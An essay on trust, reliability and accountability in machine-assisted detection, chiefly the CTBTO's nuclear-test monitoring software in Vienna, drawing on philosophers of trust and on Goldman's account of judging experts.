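# What it means to trust a machine in high-stakes detection: reliability, honesty and competence

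## What is the machine asked to do, and what is meant by trusting it?

The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna processes measurements from a worldwide network of stations for detecting nuclear explosions. Software groups the signals into a list of events, and human analysts then decide which events are real. This is an example of high-stakes detection, which means watching for something that happens rarely but has grave consequences when it does. Other examples are missile-attack warning and screening healthy people for cancer. In each case a machine handles the data first, and people have to decide how far to believe what it reports.

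The network, called the International Monitoring System (IMS), belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. States adopted the treaty in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the network, which has more than 300 stations and laboratories in over 90 countries. Its head, Robert Floyd, presents the system as a substitute for trust between governments. In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026), he writes that it "does not ask the world to trust" but gives the world a way to check.

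Even if that is so between governments, a government that checks on another through the CTBTO in Vienna still has to trust the stations, the software and the analysts. Some governments cannot redo the work themselves because, as CTBTO's *International Data Centre* acknowledges, not every member state has the staff or technical capacity for its own data centre.

### From sensor to decision

A detector is the whole system that turns sensor data into a report that an event did or did not happen. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the stages of the one in Vienna. Software first searches each station's recordings separately for disturbances in the ground, the water or the air, and measures their time, size and direction. It then works out which signals from different stations came from the same event, which is hard because an ordinary day has more than 100 earthquakes. Member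 states receive three successive lists of results, one, four and six hours after the event, each based on more data than the one before.

Up to this point no person has intervened. Analysts now examine every event on the third list. They throw out events that are not real, separate events that the software merged, rejoin events that it split, and search for events that it missed. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1,270,000 events on the automatic lists between June 1999 and May 2023. The analysts' list for the same years has 945,000, of which 760,000 had enough station data to enter the official Reviewed Event Bulletin.

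Another program then tries to set aside the natural events in that bulletin. Near a station, an earthquake typically produces small P-waves (the faster kind) and large S-waves, while an explosion usually does the reverse. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can place a bomb. Only radioactive particles and gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, and they may take days or weeks to drift to a station. The member states make the final judgement on a suspicious event.

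A kitchen smoke alarm has the same structure. A sensor measures particles in the air, a circuit compares the reading with a fixed level, and a person who hears the siren decides whether to leave the house. That level is the alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which the detector raises an alarm. A miss is a real event that the detector does not report, such as a fire that doesn't set off the siren. A false alarm is a report with no real event behind it, such as a siren set off by burnt toast. With the same sensor, moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. A lower threshold catches smaller fires but causes more false alarms, while a higher one causes fewer false alarms but lets some fires grow.

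The base rate is how often the event occurs among the cases examined, whatever the detector reports. In a kitchen, very few of the occasions when particles reach the sensor are fires, so toast sets off most sirens even if the alarm is a good one. Ground truth is the record of what happened that people score the detector against. For the smoke alarm, somebody establishes it by looking at the toaster.

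Nuclear testing has a far lower base rate than kitchen fires. Floyd counts fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions since 1996, while the reviewed bulletins contain 760,000 events. That is fewer than one explosion for every 60,000 events.

### Hours or minutes

Test monitoring leaves time for people to correct the machine. Qorbani and colleagues report that the IDC currently aims to issue its reviewed bulletin within ten days, and will have two days once the treaty is in force. A false event on the automatic list takes up some of an analyst's time but does not start a war.

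Attack warning runs through a similar chain much faster. A Cold War U.S. Senate document lists the American components: satellites and radars, then computers and communication links, then command posts. According to a 2020 timeline by Global Zero, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile one minute after launch. The missile can destroy its target about thirty minutes after launch, and NTI, a research group on nuclear threats, says officials lose part of that time working out whether the alarm is false.

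The president must use the remaining time to confer and decide. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the president confers with the defence secretary and military advisers, who assess the possible attack, and the head of US Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation. The officers advise, but the president has the authority to order a launch (Congressional Research Service, 2021, 2024). A Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive (2019) accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but argued that policy should not require it.

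The shortage of time also affects the alarm threshold. Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning, as summarised by the Nautilus Institute (2026), includes a doctrine for regional theatres of war that accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert the forces there. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technologies to detect and track potential threats. An automatic list in Vienna is a first draft that analysts will rewrite, whereas a missile warning may get only a few minutes of human scrutiny. The person who receives the warning therefore depends much more on the machine having been right the first time.

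### Three lists of what trust rests on

In May 2018 Elena Tomuta, then head of the software applications section at the IDC, spoke about what it had taken to establish trust in a new program there. Her section was replacing hand-written rules for building events out of signals with software that learns from past bulletins. At the *AI for Good Global Summit* (2018), a meeting in Geneva run by ITU, a United Nations agency, she started from the Oxford dictionary's definition of trust, "firm belief in the reliability, truth, or ability of someone or something", and asked what each part meant for her program.

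Ability meant doing the intended task, which was to give the analysts a better starting list than the old rules did. Her team used the analysts' reviewed bulletin as the ground truth for measuring this. The new program found about 80% of the events in that bulletin, an improvement of about 15% on the old rules, while about 40% of the events it built were false. Nobody can directly check which events occurred, and an event that both the software and the analysts overlook does not count as a miss.

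Tomuta connected reliability with risk, above all the risk of missing a man-made explosion. Critics had objected that the program learned almost entirely from natural events and might overlook the rare artificial ones. Her team chose the program's features with this bias in mind, then found that the new software also did better than the old on man-made events from regions with little earthquake activity.

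Her third heading, belief, was about people. The strongest resistance came from outside experts, the geophysicists and acousticians who advise on the system and approve changes to it. She had expected more resistance from the analysts who would use the program every day. The experts complained that the model was "not physical" and that it was a black box. Tomuta's slides, in *Trustworthy AI Systems*, list the responses: open code, explanations of the model and of individual events, and involving the sceptics in testing. She thought involving the sceptics mattered most. She gave no heading to truth, the second of the dictionary's three words.

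The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that to place trust intelligently, people need some sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters". The University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1* traces this formula to her 2002 lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She added motivation to the list in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*

A third list comes from management research on trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. They trace the other party's trustworthiness to ability (skill in a specific domain), benevolence (wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive) and integrity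 (holding to principles the truster finds acceptable).

| | Tomuta | O'Neill | Mayer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Ability | Competence | Ability |
| Dependable performance | Reliability, as a low risk of missing an explosion | Reliability | No heading; falls under integrity |
| Truthfulness | In the dictionary entry, but no heading in the talk | Honesty | No heading; falls largely under integrity |
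| Good intentions | None | Motivation, in the 2009 lecture | Benevolence |
| The truster's own outlook | Belief | None | Propensity to trust |

The largest disagreement is over intentions. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own, and they deny that predictability is enough. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. This argument is good for bosses but has less force for a seismic program, which has no interests to serve at the analyst's expense. Mayer later took up this difficulty with the computer scientist Singh in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. They concede that integrity, and benevolence even more, are hard to ascribe to a purely technical artefact, and they propose assessing the machine together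 with the organisation that uses it. In Vienna, that would bring in the CTBTO and the states that host its stations, which do have interests.

O'Neill's three qualities are the easiest to apply to the machine itself, provided each is defined without presupposing a mind. A detector's reliability is how dependably it gives correct results over time under stated conditions. Its competence is its ability to do the particular task, including on the cases that matter most. Tomuta's test on man-made events, which she discussed under reliability, measures competence in this sense. Honesty is harder to define this way because, for a person, it means not misleading others about what one believes. A machine's honesty can only mean that its reports match what it measured and computed, and the resulting level of confidence.

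### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

All these qualities belong to the thing that people depend on, and together they make up its trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who depends on it, and people can trust what is untrustworthy or distrust what is trustworthy. O'Neill cites the professionals who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who refused a sound measles vaccine. She is impatient with opinion polls for the same reason. A British poll in 2007 found that 90% of people trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, which describes public attitudes but doesn't help a patient judge a particular doctor. A survey of how much analysts like their software would likewise not show whether the software is trustworthy.

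Reliance, by contrast, means acting on the assumption that someone or something will perform as expected, which a person can do without any confidence that it will. Singh and Mayer observe that people may rely on a thing simply because they lack a workable alternative. A president with a few minutes left to decide and a government without a data centre are both in that position.

Many philosophers think that trust demands more of its object than reliance does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports an example from Katherine Hawley in which a shelf gives way under a vase. The owner may reasonably feel disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. It is disputed whether a detector differs from a shelf in this respect. A less disputed point in the same literature is that people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. You might trust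 a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after your daughter. Likewise, it makes sense to trust a seismic network to notice a large explosion, but not to establish on its own that the explosion was nuclear.

### How the qualities come apart

For both people and detectors, a good score on reliability, honesty or competence is weak evidence of the other two. In the 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill mentioned friends who are competent and honest but too forgetful to post a letter, and others who overestimate what they can do.

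A program that labeled every event in the Vienna bulletin "not a nuclear test" would be perfectly consistent and, at the base rate given above, right more than 99.99% of the time. Its overall record would make it seem extremely reliable. But it would miss every test, so it would have no competence on the cases people built the network to detect.

A program might distinguish explosions from earthquakes correctly nine times in ten, but attach a probability of 99.9% to every verdict. An analyst who trusted that figure would expect one error in a thousand verdicts and would get a hundred. The program is competent, but its reports are misleading about how much the data support its verdicts. In a person, we might attribute this to vanity or poor self-knowledge before we called it a lie, so "honesty" is a slightly strained word for what the program lacks.

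The opposite case, a program that reports its limits accurately but has little power to classify events, already exists in Vienna. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect the screening program to set aside 32% of reviewed events as natural or otherwise non-nuclear and to keep 14% because it cannot rule them out. They expect another 35% to be too small for it to consider and 19% to have insufficient data. The program would therefore return no verdict on more than half of the events, and label them accordingly. Those labels accurately reflect what the measurements allow, but they are of little help to a government that wants to know whether one of the small events was a test.

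## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Philosophers who separate trust from reliance usually begin with what happens when each fails. Annette Baier did this in a pioneering 1986 article. One of her examples, Immanuel Kant's daily walk, is among the most famous in the literature, according to Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023). Kant set out so punctually that the people of Königsberg could supposedly use him as a clock. If he had overslept, his neighbours might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he did not walk for their benefit and they did not think he did.

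For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it involves an expectation of goodwill. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) quotes her definition of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A person who trusts someone gives him power over something she values and expects him not to use it against her. If he does, he betrays her. If she merely relies on his habits or his fear of punishment, she doesn't expect goodwill from him, so his failure can disappoint her but not betray her.

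Suppose a government secretly explodes a small nuclear device underground. Several stations record the shock, but the software in Vienna fails to connect their signals, and the analysts don't find the event when they review the automatic list, so it is missing from the reviewed bulletin. A neighbouring government reads the bulletin, concludes that no test took place, and puts off a decision about its own defences. A year later a defector reveals the test.

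On Baier's account, the software did not betray the neighbour, because it never had any goodwill to withdraw. The state that carried out the test may have betrayed the neighbour, if the neighbour had trusted its promises. The developers, the analysts, and the officials who told governments what the bulletin could show may also have done so.

### Being counted on

Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, criticises Baier's account and her own earlier one for leaving goodwill undefined. If goodwill means friendly feelings, a conscientious doctor who finds a patient tiresome lacks it, but if it also covers benevolence, honesty and conscientiousness, it means little more than having some decent motive.

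Jones starts instead from what people can do for each other that rivers and dogs cannot. We can protect ourselves from a river with embankments, but the river doesn't anticipate us. A dog can anticipate what another dog will do. A person can also take into account that someone else's plans depend on her, and the other person can plan on her doing so. Reliance and reliability apply to all of these cases, but Jones thinks we need the concepts of trust and trustworthiness for the last one.

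On her definition, a trustworthy person is competent in the relevant domain and would treat the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. To count on something is to build it into your plans, so that you end up worse off if it doesn't happen. A trustworthy person may still fail, but she will have an excuse, because either something kept her skill from succeeding or she had a weightier reason to do something else.

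Fear and self-interest don't make someone trustworthy, even when they produce the right behaviour for years. Jones cites an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer lends regimental money to a merchant, Trifonov, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies there was ever an arrangement. He had met the officer's expectations only because it was profitable.

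A detector can satisfy the first half of this definition but not the second. The program in Vienna would process signals the same way if every government stopped reading the bulletin. Its developers could make it search harder in a region where some government feels exposed, but then the developers would be responding to that government's dependence. The analysts can respond to it too, for instance by spending another hour on a doubtful signal because they know some states have no data centre of their own. If they skipped the search for missed events that night because they wanted to go home, the neighbour could say they had let it down.

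### The argument against trusting machines

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses accounts like these to argue that people cannot trust a machine at all. He opposes a proposal by a European Commission expert group that trustworthiness should belong to the AI technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Joshua Hatherley argued against trust in medical AI in the same year. The argument below follows Ferrario's summary of the two, with details added from Ryan.

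1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect them to act from a certain motive. The motive is either goodwill towards the truster or a commitment to doing what they ought to do.
2. Goodwill requires feelings. Nothing matters to a machine, so another party's dependence cannot move it.
3. Commitment requires answerability. Whoever makes a commitment must understand what others have entrusted to them, must be free to break it, and must be a fit target for blame if they do. No present machine meets these conditions.
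4. Some theorists define trust without any motive, as a prediction that the other party will perform. Machines can satisfy that definition, but it describes only reliance.
5. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Ryan concedes that people can have confidence in a machine, believe it competent, and be vulnerable to its errors, all of which he counts among the conditions for trust. He also restricts himself to systems built for specific tasks, a category that includes seismic software.

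Hardly anyone would dispute the second premise for such software. The fourth is more contentious because it excludes by definition the only kind of trust a machine could have. Ryan defends it with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, so he would count as trustworthy on a purely predictive account, which seems wrong.

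He also borrows a contrast from O'Neill. Competent people with the same evidence should reach the same judgement of someone's reliability, but they may reasonably differ about whether to trust that person, as when one party to a war is readier than another to sign a peace treaty. I find this convincing about former enemies, but it makes reliance seem the better attitude to take towards a detector, because two governments with the same test results for the same software should reach the same view of it.

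Ryan would say that the software failed when it missed the explosion, but that its developers or users breached the neighbour's trust if they had not set up adequate procedures to prevent the failure. He discusses an example from Herman Tavani in which a robot chauffeur will not run a red light on the way to hospital. The passenger feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no alternative. It would be equally unfair to accuse software of betrayal when it misses an explosion because it followed its rules.

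### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp reject the third premise's assumption that a thing without commitments cannot owe anybody anything. Carter (2023) sets out their account and then objects to it in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*. Simion and Kelp start from the idea that a thing can have obligations because it has a function. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood, although it has no intentions.

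An artefact gets functions from its designer's intentions, and it can also get them from a history of success, meaning whatever things of its kind have done that explains why they still exist. A knife has the function of cutting for both reasons. When the two sources conflict, the function based on past success generally takes priority. A machine is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to do what its functions require, and the context determines how close to perfect it must be for us to call it trustworthy without qualification.

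The obvious objection to Simion and Kelp's account is that machines can't have obligations. Carter thinks this is uncharitable, because the account needs only two modest claims, that artefacts have functions and that functions set standards. That seems right, but failing to meet a standard of this kind isn't grounds for blame. Nobody resents a heart for failing, for example. Simion and Kelp can therefore say that the software was untrustworthy because it missed the explosion, but their account gives the neighbour no reason to feel betrayed by it.

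Carter's own objection is that the account works for some AI systems but not others. It works well for a program that diagnoses cancer, which is used because it represents the facts accurately. But YouTube's recommendation system is used because it keeps people watching. If every function counts, the system is perfectly trustworthy as long as it does that, even when it recommends conspiracy theories. Simion and Kelp could reply that only the function of representing facts counts, but then most of the AI systems that attract attention would not qualify as trustworthy. AlphaCode, a program that writes computer code, would be excluded along with the YouTube system, and Carter sees no way to distinguish the two on this account.

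This objection may apply to a test detector, even though its whole purpose is to represent facts. If a function comes from past success, the detector's function depends on which facts explain its continued use. Tomuta's event-building program succeeded mainly by giving analysts a better starting list of natural events, so it could fulfil its function almost perfectly and still miss every explosion.

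Attack warning is an even harder case because no warning system has ever had to detect a nuclear missile attack, so none has a history of success at it. The system's function would have to come from its designers' intentions, and if they overlooked some type of missile, the standard would be correspondingly low. One solution is to base the standard not on the program but on the purpose of the states that built and pay for the whole network, which is to find explosions. But the standard then depends on an institution and its purposes.

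### Trusting the institution

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock argue that AI in its current form is best understood as a complex system distributed across an organisation. They want an account of its trustworthiness that neither reserves trustworthiness for full moral agents, which would make "trustworthy AI" nonsense, nor reduces it to reliability, which would make any reliable tool trustworthy, even a hammer.

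They propose three conditions, building on Purves and Davis's account of institutional trust. The system must be competent at its assigned task and responsive to the morally salient facts about the decisions it informs, and it must publicly provide evidence of both.

In Vienna, one morally salient fact is that missing an explosion is much worse than listing an earthquake that never happened. The program doesn't understand this, but people in the organisation can act on it, as Tomuta's team did when it tested the new software separately on man-made events. On this account, that test is a reason to call the system trustworthy, whereas a better score on earthquakes shows only competence.

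Purves and colleagues limit their account to systems that help decide whether an individual qualifies for some benefit or harm, as when a bank decides on a loan, and they argue that only these systems can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A test detector only produces a list of seismic events. Governments might later use that list in deciding whether a state deserves sanctions, but that is a separate decision, and a state is not an individual. The detector therefore falls strictly outside their account, although I see no reason why the three conditions could not apply to it.

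Whether the organisation betrayed the neighbour would then depend on what it did before the test. It would have let nobody down by missing a small explosion if it had published honest evidence of how poorly the software detected them, but it would have betrayed the neighbour if it had known of the weakness and published only the good results. The requirement of public evidence is hard for military warning systems to meet. An air force that keeps the performance of its sensors secret cannot meet it, however good the sensors are, and the public can at most have confidence in the people who have seen the figures.

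### Widening the word

Jones arrived at her definition by asking what people need the concept of trustworthiness for. Viehoff takes a similar approach to the dispute about machines, and asks which concept of trust people would do best to use. He compares narrow concepts, which restrict trust to agents like us, with wider ones that include objects.

His main example of a wide concept is Nguyen's, on which trusting something means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail. On this view, a climber can trust a rope, and we all trust the ground. It also follows that the people of Königsberg trusted Kant once they stopped checking whether he was on time.

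According to Viehoff, any concept of trust should separate trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and lead people to cooperate, account for the feelings that follow when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He finds that neither kind of concept is clearly better, as long as everyone knows which one they are using.

Feelings seem the hardest thing to explain for a concept of trust that covers objects as well as people, since a rope can't betray anyone. Viehoff replies that trust between people often fails without betrayal. He is only slightly annoyed when a student he trusted to attend an online appointment doesn't turn up. But a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that these cases share the sudden reversal of a settled expectation.

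The neighbouring government would feel that reversal. But it would also want to know who had let it down, and it couldn't learn that from its surprise alone. Viehoff rejects the suggestion that we can trust a phone because its failure makes us feel betrayed by its designer. He says that if the designer betrayed us, it was the designer we trusted.

In practice, not everyone uses the word "trust" knowingly. Ryan worries that people will call a machine trustworthy, think of it as they would a trustworthy person, and forget about the company behind it. Viehoff answers that we can also clear up this confusion by teaching people the wider meaning. He adds that surveys do not show that people who assess machines in terms of trust are more likely to hold the machines fully responsible.

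Viehoff also argues that someone who believes machines are not the kind of thing one can trust cannot distrust them either, and can only decline to rely on them. When large companies impose technology that is hard to understand, he thinks people need to be able to get angry at it and say they distrust it. He admits that the effects of either concept are partly an empirical matter.

This argument is stronger for a consumer facing an opaque product than for a member state of the CTBTO. A state without its own data centre may be unable to stop relying on the bulletin, so it needs some way to object. But it can say that it distrusts the organisation, which the narrow concept of trust allows.

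### Trust as a quantity

Following earlier work by Taddeo and by Loi and colleagues, Ferrario treats trust as a property that all reliance has to some degree, rather than as reliance plus an extra ingredient. Two things determine the amount. Trust is lower when a person puts more effort into monitoring, which means checking on the other party and standing ready to intervene. It is higher when the person expects a larger net gain from the reliance, and that expectation rises with confidence that the other party will succeed.

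Ferrario illustrates this with Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. But he also keeps rereading the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with much less effort. In Ferrario's view, Bob relies on the system as appropriately as they do but trusts it less. His trust could still grow with his confidence, even if the hospital required him to keep making certain checks.

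Ferrario thinks our reliance on AI should be appropriate, should not waste effort, and should result from an accurate view of what the system can do. None of these conditions requires a machine to have motives. The account also makes trust measurable in principle, although Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically tested the quantitative model.

The analysts who missed the explosion relied on an incorrect output, so their reliance was inappropriate in that case, but they had not necessarily misjudged the software. Ferrario points out that even a correct assessment of a probabilistic system will sometimes lead to a wrong decision. He would treat betrayal as part of how and why people come to trust, not as part of what trust is.

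### Is moral trust needed at all?

Even if no one can trust a machine in Baier's sense, one could argue that nothing is lost. Between people, moral trust is most useful when it stands in for proven skill. An experienced analyst might leave a night's data with a newcomer who has no track record, because the newcomer is conscientious and will ask for help when she is unsure. A machine need not start out unproven, because developers can measure its skill against ground truth before anyone uses it.

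It also isn't clear how a moral sense in the machine would help. If the software dreaded missing a nuclear test, the analyst would still have to decide whether tonight's verdict was correct, and knowing about the dread wouldn't help her. It would be more useful for the software to report with each verdict how often verdicts of that kind have been right. It could also report what the verdict depended on, for instance that it would have called the event an explosion if the estimated depth had been two kilometres less. With that information she could decide when to follow the software and when to check, which is all she wanted from trust.

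I think this is right about machines with plenty of ground truth. A hospital can follow thousands of patients to find out which of them had cancer. But there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions since 1996, so any figure for how often the software is right about explosions has to rest on a handful of cases, or on other events that somebody judged to be similar enough. The evidence again falls short, and the machine has no character for the analyst to trust instead. She still needs moral trust, but in the people who chose the comparison events, because she needs to know that they didn't pick the ones that made the software look good.

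### What an operator should do differently

Much of the disagreement is about wording. If Ryan, Simion and Kelp had the same test results for the same detector, their theories would give them no reason to offer different advice about whether to use it or how often to check it. Ryan would call the detector reliable, while Simion and Kelp would call it trustworthy. Viehoff's choice between concepts would also make no difference to an analyst who understood both.

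The disagreement about functions, however, affects how an operator should test new software before accepting it. If the software's job is whatever has kept programs like it in use, a high score on the whole bulletin is enough. If its job is what the states built the network to do, the operator has to score it separately on explosions and reject it if it does badly, even if it improves the bulletin overall. The second test is plainly the right one for Vienna.

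The difference between Jones and Ferrario also matters in practice when a manager announces that analysts should trust the software more. For Jones, this can only mean having more confidence in the people who made it, while for Ferrario it can mean spending less time on checks. Analysts in Vienna have to check the software's work, so in Nguyen's sense, too, the procedure requires them *not* to trust it. A manager who aimed for higher trust could achieve it by cutting the search for missed events. The saved hours would show up in that year's accounts, but a missed explosion might never be discovered. Ferrario would object that the reliance has to be appropriate first, and he would be right, but the operator needs ground truth to find out whether it is. The operator should therefore use the evidence about explosions to decide how much to check, and let the level of trust follow from that.

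The difference between trusting a warning system and only relying on it disappears for a president with a few minutes to decide. The president has no time to monitor the system, so low monitoring is not evidence of the president's attitude toward it. Any checking has to happen years earlier.

### Who owes an account?

If a machine cannot answer for its errors, either someone else must or nobody does. According to Ryan, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that there may be nobody to hold responsible when a machine that learns acts in ways its makers neither chose nor control. Matthias holds that blaming the makers for such actions would be unjust, and that the machine cannot bear responsibility either.

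Ryan replies that anyone who puts a product on the market has a duty to ensure it doesn't harm people, and that making the product more autonomous doesn't remove that duty. It would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. Others object that holding companies responsible would make them cautious and slow progress. Ryan answers that companies should be held responsible if that makes them careful enough to ensure their products are safe.

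These two positions are less opposed than they look, because someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Jones's trustworthy person owes an explanation whenever she fails, and sometimes the explanation clears her of blame. Matthias may be right that no individual deserves blame for a failure that nobody could have foreseen, but the organisation that deployed the machine still has to explain what it tested, what went wrong and what it will change. The table applies this distinction to different hypothetical ways the explosion could have gone unnoticed.

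| Cause of the miss | Did anyone betray the neighbour? | Who owes an account, and of what |
|---|---|---|
| The signals were too weak for the network, as the CTBTO had warned | No | The CTBTO, of what the network can detect |
| Developers tested the software only on earthquakes, and officials knowingly presented it as fit for explosions | Yes, the officials, and any developers who went along with it | Both, of what they knew and what they told governments |
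| Managers cut the search for missed events without telling member states | Yes, the managers | The managers, of the decision |
| Developers tested the software well and disclosed the results, but it failed on a pattern that nobody had foreseen | No | The CTBTO, of the tests and the repair |
| The bulletin stated its limits, but the neighbour took an empty list as proof | No | The neighbour's own officials, to their public |

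The software is the immediate cause of the error in several of these cases, but it never appears in the last column. It can produce a log of what it computed, which will help whoever has to explain the failure. But it has no obligation to provide the log, and demanding an apology from it would make no sense.

From outside, the neighbour may be unable to tell which case it is in, or to name anyone. It may feel only that "Vienna" has let it down. Buechner and Tavani think trust can be diffuse in this way, spread over a network of people, groups and machines. They compare it to resenting an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan accepts that such relationships are complicated but insists on separating their parts. On an auction site, for example, customers trust the company and its staff but only rely on the software. Philosophers disagree about whether we can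 trust an organisation itself or only the individuals in it. This matters less to the neighbour than whether a named office has a duty to reply.

To explain a missed explosion, the CTBTO would also need to have kept the original signals, the exact version of the software that processed them, the tests that led it to accept that version, and a record of what the analysts added and removed that night. Without these, nobody could tell whether the testing was careless or the failure was one that no reasonable test would have caught.

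## Which reasons for trusting a human expert carry over to a machine?

Most officials who read the Vienna bulletin are not seismologists, so they have to judge the people and machines behind it without being able to check the seismology. Plato raised the general problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a harder version, in which two experts contradict each other and a layperson has to decide which to believe.

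Goldman defined an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a field than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions in it. Software may have no beliefs. But Goldman (2018) later defined expertise by what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill, and that definition is easier to apply to a machine.

The layperson can't rely on her own opinion of the subject, so Goldman looks for evidence about the experts themselves. He lists five kinds: the arguments they offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. To see how far these kinds of evidence apply when the expert is a detector, suppose two states with their own data centres publish verdicts on the same small underground shock. One state's software classifies it as an earthquake and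 the other's as an explosion. An official in a third state, which has no data centre, must advise her minister.

### Arguments and agreement

Experts base their conclusions largely on statements that outsiders cannot check, which Goldman calls esoteric. The official can't tell whether the S-waves were too weak for an earthquake, or how strongly that would point to an explosion. She might still learn something by watching two human experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign, and he trusts speed and polish even less, which a well-coached witness can also display.

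A detector's nearest equivalent to an argument is an explanation attached to its verdict, such as a list of the measurements that affected it most. The official is no better able to judge that list than an expert's premises. The official also can't watch the software answer objections, because its developers do that, and how well they answer is mainly evidence about the developers. Seismologists can change a single measurement, run the program again, and repeat this a thousand times, which would be impractical with a human expert. These tests show what the verdict depends on, but only a seismologist can judge whether it *should* depend on that, so explanations are weak evidence for the official.

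Agreement looks more promising because she only has to count. Suppose three more data centres run their software on the shock and all three get "explosion". Goldman warns against counting heads, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to believe the guru than one does. He proves the point with probabilities. If one expert, X, has given a verdict, the weight that a second expert, Y, adds by agreeing is the ratio

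P(Y agrees | X is right) / P(Y agrees | X is wrong).

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time, but equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. That can happen because Y reached the conclusion independently, as a second eyewitness does, or because Y checked X's reasons for flaws.

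Copies of a program are followers in the strictest sense. If the three data centres had installed the same software and fed it the same recordings, the official would have received the same verdict three times, which is no more evidence than receiving it once. Programs from different developers can also share mistakes, though less obviously. If the developers all train them on the Vienna bulletin, the programs may all reproduce the analysts' errors. Goldman points out that human experts share teachers and textbooks too, but they are not exact copies of one another.

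The official should give much more weight to a sample of radioactive gas, because it is separate evidence for the same conclusion. If an analyst reviews the software's result and agrees with it, her agreement deserves a weight somewhere in between, depending on how hard she looked for a mistake.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that dependent agreement is not always worthless and that Goldman's proof uses an illegitimate assumption. Software offers at least one case where someone else's reliance is informative. If a data centre chose its program after testing ten rivals, that choice gives the official a reason to think well of the program. But once she knows about the choice, the centre's verdict on tonight's shock adds nothing to the same program's verdict elsewhere.

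### Credentials and interests

A degree in geophysics shows the official that experts in the subject were satisfied with the candidate's knowledge and methods. The equivalent for a machine is a certificate or an acceptance test. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think that most users of complex software must rely on institutions that certify it. Their example is KIARA, a project to build a rescue robot that could explore a suspected bomb laboratory and measure the radiation there. Hundreds of people may have written parts of the robot's software, and the police officer who steers it cannot check their work.

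Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", a document that describes the main components, how they interact, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. In Vienna, the outside experts who approve changes to the software already do some of a certifier's work.

A credential is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. Examiners test a geophysicist on a few dozen problems and infer that she can handle many others, because people who can solve those problems usually understand the subject. Software may pass the same examination by exploiting patterns in the questions, then fail when the questions change slightly. A new version may also behave differently from the one that passed.

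Goldman also allows the inference that someone trained by experts with proven skill probably has similar skill. This inference is weaker for software that has learned from the analysts' bulletins, because the bulletins mostly contain the analysts' answers, while a trainee in Vienna can also ask an analyst why she rejected an event.

Interests are easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He doesn't assume anybody lied, since an interest can distort a sincere opinion.

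Evidence about interests is almost as useful for judging a machine as for judging a human expert, as long as the official looks at the interests of the people behind it. Software has no contract to renew or ally to protect, which is an advantage over a human witness. But the people who built it may have both, and they chose the events it learned from, the events they tested it on, and the alarm threshold. If one of the two data centres belongs to a rival of the state where the shock occurred, the official should ask whether anyone outside the rival's government selected the test events.

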